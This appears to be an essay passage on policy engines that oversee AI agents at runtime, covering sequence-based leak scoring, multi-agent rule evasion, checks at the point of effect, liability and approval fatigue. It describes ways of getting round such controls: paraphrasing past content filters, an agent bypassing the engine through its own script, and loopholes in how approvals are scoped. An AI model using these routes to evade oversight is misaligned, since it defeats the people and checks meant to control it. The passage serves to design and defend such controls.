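If two policies return risks of 0.2 and 0.5 for an act, the combined score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. Kaptein and colleagues call this the probability that the act breaks at least one policy, which is correct only if the risks are independent. If both policies check for the same leak, it is counted twice and the score is too high.

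A policy must return the same number for the same facts, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. A language model cannot serve as the policy because its answers vary, but an organisation can still have one review the agent's work as a step in the task.

The design comes close to complete mediation if the agent cannot bypass the engine. An instruction in the system prompt only makes a forbidden act less likely. Ordinary access control can block acts, but it checks only the agent's identity and the type of act.

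### When each step is allowed and the sequence is not

Access control fails when the harm comes from a combination of steps. The standard example in Kaptein and colleagues is an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Many employees do both every day, but the two steps in sequence can leak the company's data.

Suppose a company labels its data from 0 (public) to 10 (secret), and gives customer records an 8. One of the policies in the paper scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has touched during the task, divided by the top of the scale. The company asks an agent for a market report:

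| Step | Permitted by itself | Most sensitive data so far | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up competitors' prices online | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the customer records | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Writes the report | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Emails the report to an outside consultant | Yes | 8 | 0.8 |

If the company has the engine stop anything that scores above 0.5, the email does not go out without a person's approval. The same email to the same consultant would have scored 0 if the agent had not read the customer records. Access control could prevent the leak only by denying the agent all access to the database or to email, which would keep it from doing its job.

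The policy doesn't take the email's contents into account, so an agent cannot get past it by paraphrasing the customer records, as it might with a filter that searches for names and card numbers. But even a message asking the consultant to move a meeting would score 0.8 if the agent sent it during the same task.

The engine can check the history quickly if it stores only what each policy needs, instead of rereading the whole history before every action. For this policy it needs to store one number. For others it might store whether a person has given approval or how many steps the agent has taken.

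Some sequences involve several agents. A bank may forbid its advisers from sharing news of pending deals with its traders. If an advisory agent that has read about a deal gives a task to a trading agent, each may stay within its own permissions while the two together break the rule. The engine can detect this only if it has a record of both agents' actions. Ticketmaster had the same problem with the Taylor Swift tickets, when 49 accounts each stayed within the limit but together exceeded it.

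### Whether anyone can see the act

A company can put a policy engine around its own agents, but a website owner such as Amazon or a university does not run the agents that visit its site. Even a company that rents an agent may receive only a log of what the agent has already done. An agent that can write code might also bypass the engine by sending an email through its own script, a problem that Kaptein and colleagues leave open.

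*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems while they run. Big providers already use the technology behind 15 of them, but Ansari found that it is reliable only if the model's operator cooperates and the user is not too skilled. A student running an open-weight agent on a laptop is both the user and the operator, so there is no one else to cooperate.

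The best response is to check an action where it takes effect. A modified agent on a private laptop still needs a bank to move money and a ticket seller to issue a ticket. If the bank's rule applies to the transfer, such as a daily limit or a fresh login for a new recipient, the bank doesn't need to know what software sent the request. Ansari likewise notes that controls outside a model can keep working after someone retrains the model to remove its refusals.

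This reply works for acts that need another party and look wrong to that party. It works badly for the quiz, because the university receives the answers but cannot see who produced them. If an agent on the reader's own computer summarises an article the publisher has already sent, the publisher has no later act to check.

Monitoring actions also reduces users' privacy. Ansari points out that monitoring each use of a model affects users much more directly than monitoring how a company trained it. A check by the recipient reveals little extra, because the bank sees the payment anyway, but a policy engine that monitors an agent's work in someone's email and files reveals far more. The engine's working memory can be as small as the number 8 in the example, but the full log that Kaptein and colleagues recommend for audits would be a valuable target for attackers.

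### Who has to answer for it

An agent's purchase involves at least a user, a provider and a platform, and each can blame the others if something goes wrong. Meng describes liability as unsettled in Chinese law and adds that the model's developer may be a separate company. Some providers' contracts make the user legally responsible for everything the agent does. This protects the provider, but a user who set a $50 limit has little control over software that spends $80.

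A rule that targets an action can hold several parties responsible. The BOTS Act covers people who get around ticket limits and resellers who should have known their tickets were obtained that way, and the FTC has used it against brokers and the platform that sold to them. Legislators could divide responsibility for an agent's purchases in a similar way. The user would be responsible for what they asked for, the provider for keeping the agent within those instructions, and the shop or bank for the check it promised to make. If the agent overspent, the provider would pay. If the user had asked for 400 tickets under invented names, the user would pay, and so would a provider that had reason to know about the request.

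Courts would still have to decide who legally performed some of these acts, as they did with Comet, and what each party should have known. The traceable records that the Chinese Opinions call for would make this easier to prove. But someone who runs an open-source agent at home may bear most of the blame, with no provider to share it.

### Approvals that nobody reads

The simplest action rule requires a person to approve anything important, but people quickly tire of this. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents produces more requests than anyone can properly review, and that a reviewer given a wall of text under time pressure may approve it without properly checking it. An agent may also have broken a rule before it asks for approval, or someone may have manipulated it into making the request through a series of harmless-looking steps.

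An agent can address this by asking less often and choosing better when to ask. Suppose it performs 400 acts a day, four of them mistakes, and its user will read only 20 requests. If the agent asks about everything and the user reads 20 requests at random, they will see one mistake every five days on average. If the agent asks only about the 20 acts that would be most harmful or hardest to undo, and two of the mistakes are among them, the user will see both that day. To do better than random reading, the selection only needs to include more than a twentieth of the mistakes.

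The content of the approval request also matters. "Send email to consultant?" is easy to approve quickly, whereas "This agent has read customer records and is now trying to email someone outside the company" gives the reader a reason to stop. A policy engine can provide that context because it has tracked the agent's earlier steps.

The rule must also specify what an approval covers. One example policy in the paper blocks a high-risk agent's outside messages until an approval appears somewhere in the task's history. Read literally, this policy would let a user's approval of a harmless email at nine o'clock also permit the leak at ten. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that someone has to decide what each approval unlocks. Tying each approval to one recipient and one document would close the gap, though the user would have to answer a few more requests.

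The Chinese Opinions face the same difficulty, since they give users the final say even over what an agent may do alone. If that meant a notification for every click, users would soon ignore them all. A readable record and an easy way to cancel would serve the principle better for a purchase the buyer can return, such as a kettle, but the agent should wait for the user's approval before making a bank transfer to a stranger.
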